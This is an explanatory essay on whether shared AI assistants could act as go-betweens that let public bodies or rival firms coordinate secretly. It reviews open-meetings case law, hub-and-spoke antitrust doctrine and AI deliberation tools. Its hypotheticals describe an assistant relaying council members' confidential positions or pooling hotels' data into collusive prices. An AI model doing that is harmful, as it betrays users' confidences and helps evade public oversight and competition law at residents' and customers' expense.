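# Can shared AI assistants let groups coordinate in secret, despite rules on open deliberation and collusion?

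## What rules keep group decisions open or independent, and how can a go-between defeat them?

Open meetings laws and competition laws both restrict private coordination. An open meetings law requires a public body, such as a city council or school board, to deliberate and vote in announced meetings that the public can attend. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, requires rival firms to set their prices and plans separately. Both are vulnerable to go-betweens, because people who never meet or write to one another can still coordinate if a go-between carries their views or data between them.

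Go-betweens have usually been people, such as city managers, lobbyists or wholesalers. An AI assistant (a language-model system that answers questions, drafts text or acts for its users) could play the same role when several council members rely on it, or when several competitors buy pricing advice from one vendor. Whether that lets a group get around the rules depends on exactly what the rules prohibit.

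### Public bodies: deciding together, in the open

Every US state has had an open meetings law since about the 1970s, according to Woodland, Ramamurthy and Hubbard's *Massachusetts Open Meeting Law Policy Brief*. California passed the Ralph M. Brown Act, which covers local bodies, in 1953, after the San Francisco Chronicle described local agencies holding secret meetings and caucuses. They did so even though state law had long required them to do their business in public, according to the California Special Districts Association's *Brown Act Compliance Manual* (2026).

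The opening section of California's open-meeting law, reprinted in San Bernardino County's *Ralph M. Brown Act* (2026), calls for open deliberation as well as open action. A resident who sees only the vote cannot tell which alternatives the members dropped, or why, and has no chance to speak before they decide. In Massachusetts, the requirements include at least 48 hours' notice with a list of topics, public access to the meeting, and minutes.

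The duties begin when enough members, usually a quorum, deliberate on something within the body's authority. A quorum is the number of members who must take part before the body can act. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Open Meeting Laws Cheat Sheet* (2023) gives the common default, a simple majority, which is three members on a council of five. States vary, and Alaska also counts any gathering of more than three members, even if a majority of the body would be higher, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Must a minimum number be present to constitute a "meeting"?* These laws don't cover an official who decides alone.

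Deliberation is an exchange of views among members on a matter before their body, but most legal definitions cover much more than debate. In Massachusetts it covers any oral or written communication among a quorum on public business, though members may receive agendas and reports that contain no member's opinion. The State of Oregon's *Serial Communications FAQ* counts gathering information and weighing alternatives as deliberation. The California Attorney General's (2026) guide to the parallel law for state bodies adds that members can deliberate without voting, just by collecting and exchanging facts before a decision.

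If these laws counted only the people in one room, members could avoid them by talking in pairs. The concept of a walking quorum addresses this by covering a series of private exchanges, each below a quorum, that together involve enough members to decide a matter. Californian lawyers call it a serial meeting, and the League of California Cities' *Open & Public VI* (2024) describes two forms. In a "daisy chain", A talks to B, B talks to C, and so on. In a "hub and spoke" meeting, one person, who may be a member or an outsider, talks to each member in turn. The Brown Act prohibits a majority from using a series of communications to deliberate "directly or through intermediaries". Courts disagree about how much proof a violation needs beyond the number of members involved.

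Staff still have to brief members, so the Act lets an employee answer questions and give information to one member at a time, as long as the employee does not pass on any other member's comments or position. Oregon illustrates the same distinction with a city administrator who asks each councillor about the permit fee for concerts in the park. In one version, the administrator keeps the answers private and uses them to prepare a staff report, and the council debates the fee in public. Oregon sees no apparent violation there. In the other version, the administrator tells the other councillors about the mayor's proposal to cut the fee by 10 per cent and a councillor's counter-proposal to raise it by 5 per cent, finds a majority for the cut and puts it on the agenda. In that case, the council appears to have broken the law. The administrator may speak to the same people in both versions, but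 passes on what councillors said to one another only in the second.

### Competitors: deciding apart

Competition law protects each firm's uncertainty about what its rivals will do. A hotel manager who does not know what the hotel across the street will charge has a reason to keep rates low enough to attract guests. Firms that want to escape this pressure need a common understanding of the price, a way to monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and a credible punishment for anyone who does not. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains how data about rivals helps with all three. For example, a firm whose sales drop can find out whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. The paper also lists benefits of sharing information, such as a better match between supply and demand.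 Because of these benefits, the law does not prohibit every exchange.

The clearest violation is an explicit agreement among competitors on prices, output or customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of optometrists who jointly refused to join a vision-care network until it raised its payments. Firms accused of price fixing may argue that they never agreed, but once a plain price-fixing agreement is proved, they have no defence, even if the prices were reasonable.

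Tacit collusion produces high prices without an agreement. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may each know that the other will match any price cut within the hour. Neither then cuts, so drivers pay more than they would in a competitive market, and they may lose just as much as they would under an illegal agreement. The FTC (1999) distinguished this interdependence from collusion in the legal sense. According to Wolters Kluwer's *OECD Workshop Addresses Algorithms and Collusion Issues*, proof of an illegal agreement has traditionally required some direct or indirect contact between the firms.

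A hub-and-spoke conspiracy is an agreement among competitors organised through a common supplier, customer or vendor. In a note published as the OECD's *Hub-and-spoke arrangements* (2019), the US government describes the common business partner as the hub, its separate dealings with each competitor as the spokes, and the agreement among the competitors as the rim. The rim is the offence, and without it there are only ordinary contracts with the same company, which American judges call a rimless wheel. Judges can infer a rim from circumstantial evidence, as the US Supreme Court did in 1939 after eight film distributors complied with a cinema operator's letter that showed each of them the other recipients.

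Both bodies of law use the image of a wheel but require different parts of it. For a council, a hub and enough spokes can suffice if members' views travel along them, while American antitrust law also requires the rim. Other jurisdictions set a lower bar, and several treat an exchange of sensitive information as an infringement in itself. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) warns that firms can break the law by exchanging such information indirectly through an algorithm provider.

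### One assistant, two settings

Suppose a five-member council must decide how much to cut from the library's budget. Member A wants a cut of 10 per cent, B wants none, and C wants 6 per cent. All three use the same AI assistant, and each tells it their position and how far they would move. The assistant tells each of them that the other two could accept 5 per cent. At the public meeting, someone moves a 5 per cent cut, and it passes three to two with little discussion. The three members never spoke to each other beforehand, but through the assistant a quorum exchanged positions, compared alternatives and settled on a number, so the residents at the meeting saw only a formality. If a city administrator had played the assistant's role, this would be the version of Oregon's example that appears to break the law. If the assistant had only answered questions about library costs, without revealing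 any member's position to the others, it would have done what the Brown Act allows staff to do.

Suppose three hotels in one town, the Station, the Harbour and the Park, send their bookings to the same pricing vendor every night. Three weeks before a festival, the Park has filled only half its rooms. Its manager cannot tell from the Park's own figures whether the whole town is quiet or guests prefer the other two hotels, and would cut the rate from $120 to $105 to be safe. The vendor's software has all three hotels' bookings, which show that the Station and the Harbour are almost full. Late arrivals will have nowhere else to go, so the software recommends $150 to the Park and similar rates to the others. No manager sees a rival's bookings, but the Park's price now depends on nonpublic competitor data, which is information that a rival does not publish and that the Park could not normally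 obtain.

Part of that increase may be harmless, since rooms are scarce that weekend. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, accepts that such vendors offer a legitimate service, with more data and skill than most of their clients have. But the vendor may aim at the hotels' joint profit and recommend a rate that is profitable only because all three charge it. Such a vendor is an unusually good hub because it receives each client's actual prices, so it can spot undercutting almost at once, and it can threaten to withdraw its service from a client that departs from the recommended rate.

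Harrington separates three legal descriptions of the resulting harm. The vendor and the hotels may have agreed to fix prices, they may have agreed to exchange information, or the vendor may have raised prices on its own without the hotels' request or knowledge. Outsiders may struggle to tell these apart. Investigators grow suspicious when an ordinary supplier discusses its customers' retail prices, but clients pay a pricing vendor to do that. In *Algorithmic price fixing*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues that the scheme becomes a full hub-and-spoke conspiracy when each subscriber agrees with the agent to charge the recommended price, even if the subscribers have not agreed on a price with each other. His test is easier to meet than the US government's account of the rim, and the courts that have heard claims about pricing software have not all ruled the same way.

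The main difference between the two settings is that council members have to make joint decisions, and do so in public, while competitors must not make them anywhere. Publicity can therefore remedy the council's violation, at least partly. Oregon advises members who have strayed into serial communications to hold a public meeting and disclose what they said, although a complaint may still follow. Publicity would not help the hotels, because announcing in the local newspaper that all three would hold at $150 would make it even easier for them to coordinate. The number of participants needed for a violation also differs. Two of the five council members may discuss the library over lunch because they fall short of a quorum, but two hotels are enough for a price-fixing agreement.

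*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast between AI systems failing to cooperate where people want cooperation and colluding, which means cooperating where people do not want it, such as in a market. The distinction matters to anyone designing an assistant to help people find common ground, because a tool that finds a figure everyone can accept is useful in an open council meeting but dangerous among rival hotels.

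### Relaying, pooling and common advice

An assistant can bring about the same outcome by three routes, and the law treats them differently.

Relaying means passing one user's views or private data to another, either openly or inside a summary, draft or recommendation. The council's assistant relays when it tells A what B and C would accept. The hotels' vendor would relay if it told the Park that the Harbour will not go below $140. Both bodies of law have long dealt with human go-betweens who do this, so relaying raises the fewest new questions. The remaining question is whether software can be an intermediary in Oregon, which defines one as "a person".

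In pooling, several users' private information goes into one store or calculation, and the output depends on all of it without reproducing any single item in recognisable form. The hotels' vendor works this way. A council's assistant would too if it drew on everything the members had confided to draft a compromise motion for A, without naming anyone. Pooling is less obviously communication between one person and another. Harrington doubts that a hotel could work out its rivals' data from the prices it receives. The OECD is more cautious, because aggregated data can still allow precise inferences about what rivals are doing. Whether or not such inferences are possible, the CMA advises a firm to make sure that rivals' confidential information does not influence its prices, even if the firm never receives it directly. For the council, much depends on what A can infer from the draft. If A knows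 that the assistant drafts motions to attract a majority, A can tell from the draft that the votes are there.

With common advice, several users receive similar recommendations because they rely on the same model, and no information passes between them. Suppose the council's assistant has no shared memory. A, B and C each ask it privately how much to cut, without mentioning a colleague, and it recommends 5 per cent to each of them for the same reasons. Or suppose each hotel gives a general-purpose model only its own bookings, and the model advises each to hold its rate at $150 and match any cut. The vote and the room rates could be exactly the same as before.

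Both bodies of law have the most difficulty here, because investigators look for a communication or an agreement and find neither. Oregon's rule covers an intermediary who shares information received from members, but in this case the assistant shares none. Massachusetts requires a communication between or among a quorum. The nearest precedent is permissive. The League of California Cities advises that an informational memo to a whole council does not violate the Brown Act. But residents may be able to obtain such a memo as a public record, while they may not know that three private sessions with a model took place. Connecticut defines a meeting more broadly. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *What constitutes a meeting subject to the law*, the definition includes "any communication by or to a quorum" to discuss or act on a matter. Read literally, that might cover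 identical advice to three members, though treating separate answers to separate questions as one communication stretches the wording somewhat.

In competition law, firms that take advice from the same source each have a link to the adviser but no agreement with each other, so any high prices that follow look like tacit collusion. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) concluded that existing law already covers software that carries out an agreement between people, but may not cover algorithms that arrive at high prices without any communication. Britain can partly address this problem because the CMA can use a market investigation to remedy coordination without first proving that the firms had a common understanding.

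There are also good reasons for the law's tolerance. Councillors have always read the same staff reports and hotel managers the same trade press, and a ban on similar advice would prohibit much innocent behaviour. But users lose this protection once they agree among themselves to rely on the model. If the three managers agree to subscribe to it, or to follow whatever it recommends, that counts as an agreement with one another even if they share no data.

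## When do private talks through a go-between count as a secret meeting?

American courts agree that a quorum discussing public business together in private is holding a meeting, but they disagree about whether it is still a meeting when the members only speak separately to the same go-between. The Iowa Supreme Court examined such an arrangement in a case from Warren County, where an administrator relayed objections and compromises among three elected supervisors until they agreed on which county jobs to abolish.

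### Three supervisors and an administrator

The county's board of supervisors consisted of Douglas Shull, Steve Wilson and Dean Yordi, so any two of them made a majority. In May 2013 they hired Mary Jean Furler as county administrator to help make the government more efficient. According to the court's account, written by Justice Wiggins (2016) in *Hutchison v. Shull*, by January 2014 each supervisor was meeting Furler separately to discuss reorganising a workforce of about 175 people, and no two of them attended the same discussion.

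Neither Furler nor the supervisors mentioned the plan at the public budget workshops that winter, and on 4 March the board unanimously approved a budget that still included salaries and raises for all employees. The only public sign of the plan was a resolution on 4 February appointing Wilson to review the workforce. Wilson, who was in Mexico at the time, had told his colleagues through Furler that he would accept, and he then handed the work to her. By the end of February, she had identified everyone whose job she would recommend abolishing.

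Furler and a consultant, Frank Bonnett, wrote up the recommendations in a report and revised it about a hundred times. Furler discussed it with each supervisor separately and passed on their concerns to the others. Shull, for instance, wanted to keep the board secretary. Furler told Yordi and Wilson, who objected that the secretary was Shull's friend and that the public would suspect favouritism. She took the objection back to Shull, and he gave way. The supervisors settled the severance terms in much the same way. At the end of each conversation, Furler checked whether the supervisor would approve the part of the plan they had just discussed.

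In late March county officials told the affected employees about the plan and sent them home with their belongings before their shifts ended. Six of them sued on 16 April. Two days later the board held an open meeting of about twenty minutes on the reorganisation. Furler left copies of the previously unreleased report on a table at the back of the room minutes before the meeting began. The supervisors unanimously approved the report and the severance agreements without discussing either or taking public comments.

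The trial judge found that the supervisors had used Furler as a "conduit" to deliberate, and neither side appealed that finding. But the judge ruled for the county because Iowa law defines a meeting as a gathering of a majority "in person or by electronic means", and no majority had gathered.

### Attending a meeting through someone else

The county had a strong precedent. In 1980 the same court had considered a case in which Dubuque city council members, alone or in pairs, interviewed seven finalists for city manager. The court found no violation, partly because separate gatherings could together count as a meeting only if they took place close together in time. Iowa's legislature had also considered bills in 2005 and 2009 that would have treated a series of small gatherings as a meeting, but passed neither.

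Wiggins avoided the precedent by treating each conversation separately. He reasoned that a single conversation could be a complete meeting if Furler took part as the legal agent of an absent supervisor. A legal agent is authorised to act for another person, and the agent's acts count as that person's own. He quoted an old Iowa case for the principle: "He who acts through another acts by and for himself." On this reasoning, when Furler argued Yordi's position to Shull, Shull attended in person and Yordi attended through Furler, which made two supervisors out of three. The number of days between conversations therefore no longer mattered.

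He gave two main reasons for reading agency into a statute that does not mention it. First, the legislature had told courts to resolve ambiguities in favour of openness. Second, the common law of agency was older than the open meetings law, so legislators could expect judges to apply it. He also thought a narrower reading would encourage officials to use agents to evade the law.

Under the resulting test, the go-between must have authority to act for the member, and both must have shown that they assent to the arrangement. Neither requires a written contract. A member can grant authority by implication, and a go-between can show assent by carrying out the task. A challenger may rely on circumstantial evidence, but must show that the relationship more likely than not existed. The court left open whether apparent authority, where an official only seems to have authorised someone, could ever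 be enough in local government.

Under this test, ordinary staff work remains lawful, so supervisors may ask an administrator for information or talk through the available options. The Warren County supervisors went further by using Furler to negotiate with one another and resolve their differences.

The Supreme Court did not find that the supervisors had broken the law. It sent the case back because the trial judge had never considered whether Furler was anyone's legal agent. The judge was to determine what authority the supervisors had given her and whether she had stayed within it, and to find a violation if she had. Iowa judges can void a decision made in an illegal closed session, but the Supreme Court told the judge to consider whether the vote on 18 April had cured the problem.

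### The dissenters' case for a clear rule

Three of the seven justices dissented. Justice Waterman complained that the majority had replaced a clear, easily followed rule with a vague standard. Before *Hutchison v. Shull*, officials could check whether they were following the rule by counting the members in the room. After the decision, an official who met with the administrator to prepare for a public meeting had to consider whether a judge might later call the administrator somebody's agent. Iowa officials who guess wrong can be personally liable for a challenger's legal fees unless they acted in reasonable good faith or relied on a court opinion or a lawyer's advice.

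Waterman also thought the agency theory contradicted itself. Iowa law prohibits supervisors from delegating matters of judgment, and Furler could not have voted in a supervisor's place at a public meeting, so he asked how she could act as a supervisor in private. But the majority concluded from the same rule that, because deliberation involves judgment, members should not be able to hand it to someone else outside the public's view. The majority's argument is stronger, because it would be strange if supervisors could escape the open meetings law by pointing out that they had also broken the rule on delegation.

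Justice Mansfield's dissent is harder to answer. He distinguished a conduit, who carries messages, from a proxy, who has power to decide. A baseball team's general manager is a conduit if the owner tells him to offer a named player a particular salary. He is a proxy if the owner lets him sign whichever players would improve the team, because he then exercises judgment on the owner's behalf. The trial judge had called Furler a conduit, and Mansfield thought supervisors who exchanged messages through her were no more holding a meeting than if they had used the mail or a carrier pigeon.

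Wiggins replied, in effect, that Furler had done more than deliver messages, since she discussed and evaluated the plan with each supervisor. But he never said how much discretion makes a messenger a legal agent who can deliberate for someone else. Most go-betweens have some discretion, if only over what to pass on and how to phrase it, so where that threshold lies will often decide the case.

The ruling also had little support from other courts. According to Waterman, no other appellate court had adopted the theory, and the employees had not argued it. The theory came from a brief by the Iowa Newspaper Association and the Iowa Freedom of Information Council. The majority cited a 2001 Georgia case in which the judges referred to a quorum "or its agents", but those judges found no violation where a county administrator spoke to commissioners individually over a period of time.

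### Why Texas judges struck down a ban on circumvention

The Iowa case was a civil suit. In Texas, members who take part in a walking quorum can go to jail, and judges there insisted on a more precise rule.

Craig Doyal was a member of the Montgomery County Commissioners Court, the county's governing board. Prosecutors accused him of discussing the possible structure of a road bond, planned for November 2015, in a group smaller than a quorum. They used a statute that made it a crime for a member to knowingly conspire "to circumvent this chapter" by meeting in numbers below a quorum for secret deliberations. In *State v. Doyal* (2019), with an opinion by Presiding Judge Keller, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held the provision unconstitutionally vague and ended the prosecution.

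A criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it prohibits and for police and prosecutors to apply it consistently. Judges require more clarity when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what it prohibits will avoid saying things they have a right to say. Texas argued that its statute punished the conduct of meeting, not speech. Keller answered that the statute punished meeting only when the purpose was to deliberate, which people do by speaking.

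She then looked for text that would make the offence definite. The rest of the Texas Open Meetings Act applied only to a quorum, and its definitions of "meeting" and "deliberation" both required one. Members who met in smaller numbers therefore could not literally deliberate "in violation of this chapter", so "circumvent" had to mean something other than violate. A conspiracy to violate a law would normally be clear enough, but here an official had to imagine conduct that resembled a violation without being one, and then avoid it. The requirement to act "knowingly" did not help, since nobody can know they are circumventing a law if it is unclear what circumventing it means.

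To show how broadly the word might apply, Keller imagined a nine-member board with a quorum of five. One member wants the board to adopt a rule, so she visits four colleagues separately and asks each for their vote. Five members have then taken part in private talks about the rule, which may be a walking quorum or ordinary lobbying.

Suppose instead that the member knows one colleague already supports the rule and lobbies only three others, or knows that three support it and lobbies only one. The member is still trying to secure five votes in private, though fewer than five people have talked. Or suppose that seven members have made up their minds, four on one side and three on the other, and the two undecided members talk privately, which could settle the outcome. If "circumvent" covers any private effort to determine a majority vote, all of these conversations might be crimes, and the members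 would have no reliable way to tell beforehand.

Texas proposed to limit the offence to walking quorums, as its attorney general had done in a 2005 opinion. Keller replied that courts did not agree on what a walking quorum was. A Louisiana appellate court had used the term for a single meeting during which members step in and out so that a quorum is never present at once. A Hawaii appellate court had found that a series of one-on-one conversations about council business circumvented the spirit of the law. Keller concluded that legislators should choose between such definitions.

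In a separate opinion in the same case, *The State of Texas v. Craig Doyal*, Judge Slaughter agreed that the prosecution had to end but did not find the law vague. Officials had to take training that covered walking quorums, and most of the hypothetical members would not have had the guilty state of mind that the offence required. The training used a real example from San Antonio. On the night before a budget vote, council members held a series of telephone calls and private discussions, while the city manager kept count of those present so that a quorum would never be in his office at once. They then signed a memorandum recording what they had agreed. A federal judge readily found a violation in 2001.

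Better drafting would not necessarily cure Slaughter's own objection. Members could meet privately to talk about golf but not about public business, so whether they had broken the law depended on what they said. Under a 2015 US Supreme Court decision about outdoor signs, a restriction that depends on the subject of speech is valid only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Slaughter accepted that open government was such an interest, but not that Texas had shown a need to criminalise informal policy discussions. No other judge joined this part of the reasoning, and in 2012 a federal appeals court had upheld the Act's main ban on closed meetings as a neutral regulation of time, place and manner. Slaughter thought the 2015 decision had undermined that ruling.

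### What a Texas official must now know

Legislators replaced the offence within months. *Prohibiting certain communications outside of open meetings* (2019), a bill analysis by the Texas House Research Organization, summarised the case for the new version. Supporters argued that without a ban on walking quorums, nothing would stop governing bodies from doing public business in small private groups. The analysis listed no opponents, and the House passed the bill by 145 votes to 1.

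The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1640* dropped the language of conspiracy and circumvention and described the prohibited conduct directly. A member commits the offence only if all of the following are true:

- The member knowingly takes part in at least one of a series of communications, each of them outside an authorised meeting and about an issue within the body's jurisdiction.
- Fewer than a quorum of members take part in each communication, but the members who take part in the series add up to a quorum.
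- The member knew at the time that the series involved a quorum or would come to involve one.
- The member also knew that the series would amount to a deliberation once a quorum had taken part.

The bill also redefined deliberation as a "verbal or written exchange" on an issue within the body's jurisdiction, so emails and text messages count. The exchange may be among a quorum of members or between a quorum and another person. The bill kept the original offence's penalty of one to six months in jail, a fine of $100 to $500, or both.

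The new wording settles most of the nine-member examples. A member who lobbies one colleague, or three, has not created a series that includes five people. But if that member learned of a colleague's support in an earlier private conversation, that conversation may belong to the same series and bring the total to five. The two undecided members may talk freely. The member who lobbies four colleagues is at risk, at least if the plan from the start was to speak to all of them. A colleague who takes one of those calls without knowing about the others commits no offence.

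The two knowledge requirements therefore protect people whom someone else has drawn into a walking quorum, but they also make a violation harder to prove. Prosecutors must show what the accused member understood about the other members' conversations at the time of their own, so evidence that five members spoke to the same person is not enough.

It remains somewhat unclear when talks through a go-between count. The new text does not require members to speak to each other, and its reference to "another person" suggests that separate conversations with one administrator can form a series. Read literally, it might also cover three members of a five-member council who each phone the city manager with questions about the same item, if each knows that the others are doing so. The bill added no exception for staff briefings, so Waterman's worry about officials who only want to prepare for a meeting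 could arise in Texas too, where they could face jail. Slaughter's objection also still applies, since the offence depends on the subject that members discuss.

### Wisconsin: an agreement to act together

Wisconsin judges have focused on whether members committed to a common course of action. In 1976, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *State ex rel. Lynch v. Conta*, which concerned private meetings where Democrats on the legislature's finance committee discussed the state budget. The court warned that members could avoid the appearance of a quorum by meeting in smaller groups "who agree through mutual representatives to act and vote uniformly". A mutual representative is a go-between, so the court recognised the problem forty years before Iowa did.

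Eleven years later the court set out a more general test. Four of the eleven members of Milwaukee's sewerage commission had met privately to break a deadlock over the budget, which needed a two-thirds majority. Justice Bablitch (1987), in *State Ex Rel. Newspapers v. Showers*, held that the open meetings law applies when members meet to engage in government business and there are enough of them to determine the outcome. Four votes could block the budget, so four members were enough, even though they came from opposing factions and might never have voted together. Bablitch also remarked that the law would apply if members held enough proxies to make up a realistic majority. Wiggins later cited this remark to support his agency theory, but the Milwaukee commissioners had held no proxies, so the court did not need to decide the point.

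When members talk in a series of smaller groups, Wisconsin judges also require an express or tacit agreement. In *Zecchino*, a 2018 case, the Dane County board had voted 18 to 16 against renewing a billboard company's lease near the county airport. One supervisor had emailed colleagues before the vote, criticised the billboards and tracked likely votes. The company lost its case because most of the emails received little or no reply and none of them reflected an agreement to vote together.

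Judge Seidl (2021), in *Heather Holmes v. City of Rhinelander City Council*, applied the agreement test to a closer case. Four of a council's seven members had discussed their president's conduct in small groups. The city administrator emailed a draft letter to one of them, and after further conversations all four signed a version that asked whether the president might be more comfortable giving up the post. The court found no walking quorum because the members had agreed to send a letter but not on any formal action by the council, and sharing views about a colleague was not enough. The decision shows how much private discussion the test permits, but it carries limited weight because it is unpublished and concerned only what the complaint alleged.

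This approach lets members lobby one another and float ideas without fear of a lawsuit. But it also lets them rehearse the whole debate in private, as long as they never promise a vote. Residents who suspect a private deal must also prove what its participants have most reason to hide.

### Mississippi: the intention to stay below a quorum

The city council in Columbus, Mississippi, had six members and needed four for a quorum. Over two months in 2014, the mayor held four pairs of private gatherings, each time seeing three members first and the other three later that day to discuss the same topic. Three pairs were about retail development and the fourth was about repairs to a public building. A reporter asked to sit in on the last pair and was refused. Soon afterwards, the city announced how it would manage the building project.

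Justice Chamberlin (2017), in *City of Columbus v. Commercial Dispatch*, upheld a finding that the city had broken the law. The gatherings were planned, concerned public business and led to policy, and the organisers had deliberately kept each one below a quorum. Chamberlin stressed that the holding was specific to these facts.

The city had argued that there was no evidence of any member discussing the topics with more than two colleagues, "directly or by proxy". The court inferred an intention to avoid the law from the arrangement itself, so nobody had to show that the mayor told the afternoon group what the morning group thought. This makes Mississippi's test unusually useful against a discreet go-between, but it also relies on the idea of circumvention that Texas judges found hopelessly unclear two years later. Both results are defensible, partly because Mississippi's Ethics Commission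 had only ordered the city to comply in future, while Doyal faced a criminal conviction.

### Nevada, Montana and the narrower view

The Nevada Supreme Court case *Dewey v. Redevelopment Agency of Reno* (2003) arose from private staff briefings about the Mapes Hotel, an old building in central Reno. According to NNBW's *High Court rejects open meeting argument in Reno case*, two members of the agency's board attended one briefing and three attended another, where they discussed the staff's evaluation of six bids to demolish or restore the hotel. Two weeks later, the board held a six-hour public hearing and voted to demolish it.

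The Nevada Supreme Court held that back-to-back briefings of groups smaller than a quorum are lawful unless there is substantial evidence of serial communications amounting to action or deliberation towards a decision. So hearing the same presentation does not prove that the members of a quorum exchanged views. The court added that members below a quorum may privately discuss issues and even lobby for votes, as Keller noted in her survey. The six-hour hearing also makes this case look very different from the twenty-minute vote in Warren County.

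*Dewey* may make Nevada law seem more permissive than it is today. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003) pointed out that the state legislature specifically banned serial meetings in 2001, after the briefings but before the court ruled on them.

Montana's Supreme Court went further in *Willems v. State* (2014), declining to recognise a "constructive quorum" and holding that serial one-on-one discussions are not a meeting. In his dissent, Waterman listed this decision alongside rulings from Alabama, Nebraska, Washington and other states that also require a majority, or its equivalent, to gather. Nebraska's judges gave the best defence of this narrow definition of a meeting. They reasoned that the public gains little if officials must remain ignorant of an issue until residents are invited to comment, or cannot suggest alternatives to one another in private.

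### The tests compared

California has the broadest prohibition of these states because the Brown Act covers intermediaries and bars staff from relaying members' views. A California appellate court has also treated one-on-one telephone calls as a violation when they served as a poll to reach a collective decision.

| State | Agreement on a course of action | Exchange of views | Intent or knowledge | Closeness in time |
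|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not required | Required, directly or through an intermediary | No separate requirement | Not required |
| Iowa | Not required | Required, among members attending in person or through a legal agent | No separate requirement, though efforts to avoid the law can help to prove the agent's authority | Not required if a legal agent stands in for a member; otherwise required |
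| Texas (since 2019) | Not required | Required, among a quorum or between a quorum and another person | Member must know that the series will involve a quorum and amount to deliberation | Not required |
| Wisconsin | Required, express or tacit | Required, but not sufficient | Purpose of engaging in government business | Not required |
| Mississippi | Not required | Discussion of public business, without proof that views passed between groups | Intent to avoid the law | No fixed limit, though the paired gatherings took place on the same day |
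| Nevada (*Dewey*) | Not required if there is deliberation towards a decision | Substantial evidence required | No separate requirement | Back-to-back briefings are not enough in themselves |
| Montana (*Willems*) | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | One-on-one talks are not a meeting, however close together |

Warren County's supervisors would probably have lost in most of these states, and only Montana's rule would clearly have protected them. Furler told each supervisor what the others thought, which California prohibits. She also collected their commitments, from which a Wisconsin judge could infer an agreement. The supervisors admitted designing the method to avoid triggering the open meetings law, which would give a Mississippi court evidence of intent and a Texas prosecutor evidence of knowledge.

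The states' tests lead to different results when a go-between does less. If Furler had told each supervisor the others' concerns but never asked how anyone would vote, California's rule would still apply, while a Wisconsin court might find no agreement. If she had spoken to all three but told none of them what the others said, California would treat the talks as staff briefings, but a Mississippi court might still object if the supervisors had arranged them to avoid a public discussion.

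Secret meetings are harder to establish when a go-between passes on members' views without their knowledge. In Iowa, a member who has not authorised anyone to speak for them has no legal agent. In Texas, a member who does not realise that a quorum is involved has committed no offence. In Wisconsin, members who never agreed to the relay have no common plan for a court to find. Yet each member may arrive at the public meeting already knowing what the others will accept.

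## Can an AI assistant be that go-between for a public body?

An AI assistant can pass council members' views to one another, sometimes without being asked. No court appears to have decided whether members who deliberate this way are holding a secret meeting, so the answer depends on tests that judges and legislators developed for human go-betweens such as Furler, the Warren County administrator.

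### How an assistant could carry members' views

Elected officials already use AI assistants for ordinary research. In Santa Clara, California, officials used ChatGPT at two public meetings in early 2025, according to Local News Matters' *AI in public meetings* (2025). Council member Kelly Cox looked for gaps in contracts for World Cup games, and Mayor Lisa Gillmor researched competitors to the merchandiser Fanatics. Their colleague Suds Jain likened ChatGPT to Google, which he sometimes searches during meetings. The article gives no sign that Cox or Gillmor learned a colleague's position from ChatGPT or was trying to avoid the public.

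A whole council can still end up using the same AI assistant through ordinary use. In Dublin, councillors asked for every elected member to be sent a training video on Microsoft Copilot, according to Dublin Inquirer's *As workload gets heavier, councillors eye up AI assistants*. Once several members use the same system, it matters whether one member's session can draw on information from another's.

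An assistant in a private chat normally doesn't pass information between members, because it works from what one member types and any files or memory attached to that member's account. In a shared workspace, though, three members can open the same draft budget motion, comment on it and ask the assistant for a version that meets everyone's objections. A member who never reads the comments can ask for a summary and learn that two colleagues want a smaller cut.

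Shared memory is harder to notice. Suppose a city clerk sets up one project for the council, uploads the budget reports and invites all five members. If the assistant remembers each member's chats separately, the members share only the reports. But if it stores everyone's chats together and searches them whenever it answers, one member may get a suggestion shaped by something another told it in confidence. The two designs could look identical on the member's screen. A city attorney would have to find out what the assistant can retrieve, as well as which pages each member can open, to tell them apart.

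Members could also use personal delegates, AI agents that each learn one person's views and then exchange proposals with other people's agents. Their whole purpose is to pass positions between members.

### Mediators and delegates that already exist

Researchers have built such systems to help people agree. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested in 2024 in experiments with 5,734 participants. Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, much as in a ranked-choice election, and returned the leading statements. The participants voted on these and criticised the winner. The models then wrote revised versions, and the group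 voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight. Results were similar with a demographically representative sample of the British public.

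The experiments are good evidence that software can find wording a divided group will accept. They are weaker evidence about councils, because the participants held no office, their statements weren't binding, and they had little reason to bargain or bluff. But the simulated election shows how much a mediator could infer. If three council members privately gave such a system their opinions, it could estimate the votes for every version of a motion without asking anyone to commit.

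*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate while their users are absent. An agent interviews its user and records what it learns in a memory. On a schedule the user sets, it then joins open deliberations where it judges that it knows enough to represent the user. Each agent has its own memory, but it can read all the opinions that agents in a deliberation write from theirs. It can also propose a statement and rank the candidates, and a voting method picks the winner. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

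Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them, but they may not know about most of the deliberations their agent joins. Low and Duys report in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that getting people to come back and check was at least as hard as representing them accurately.

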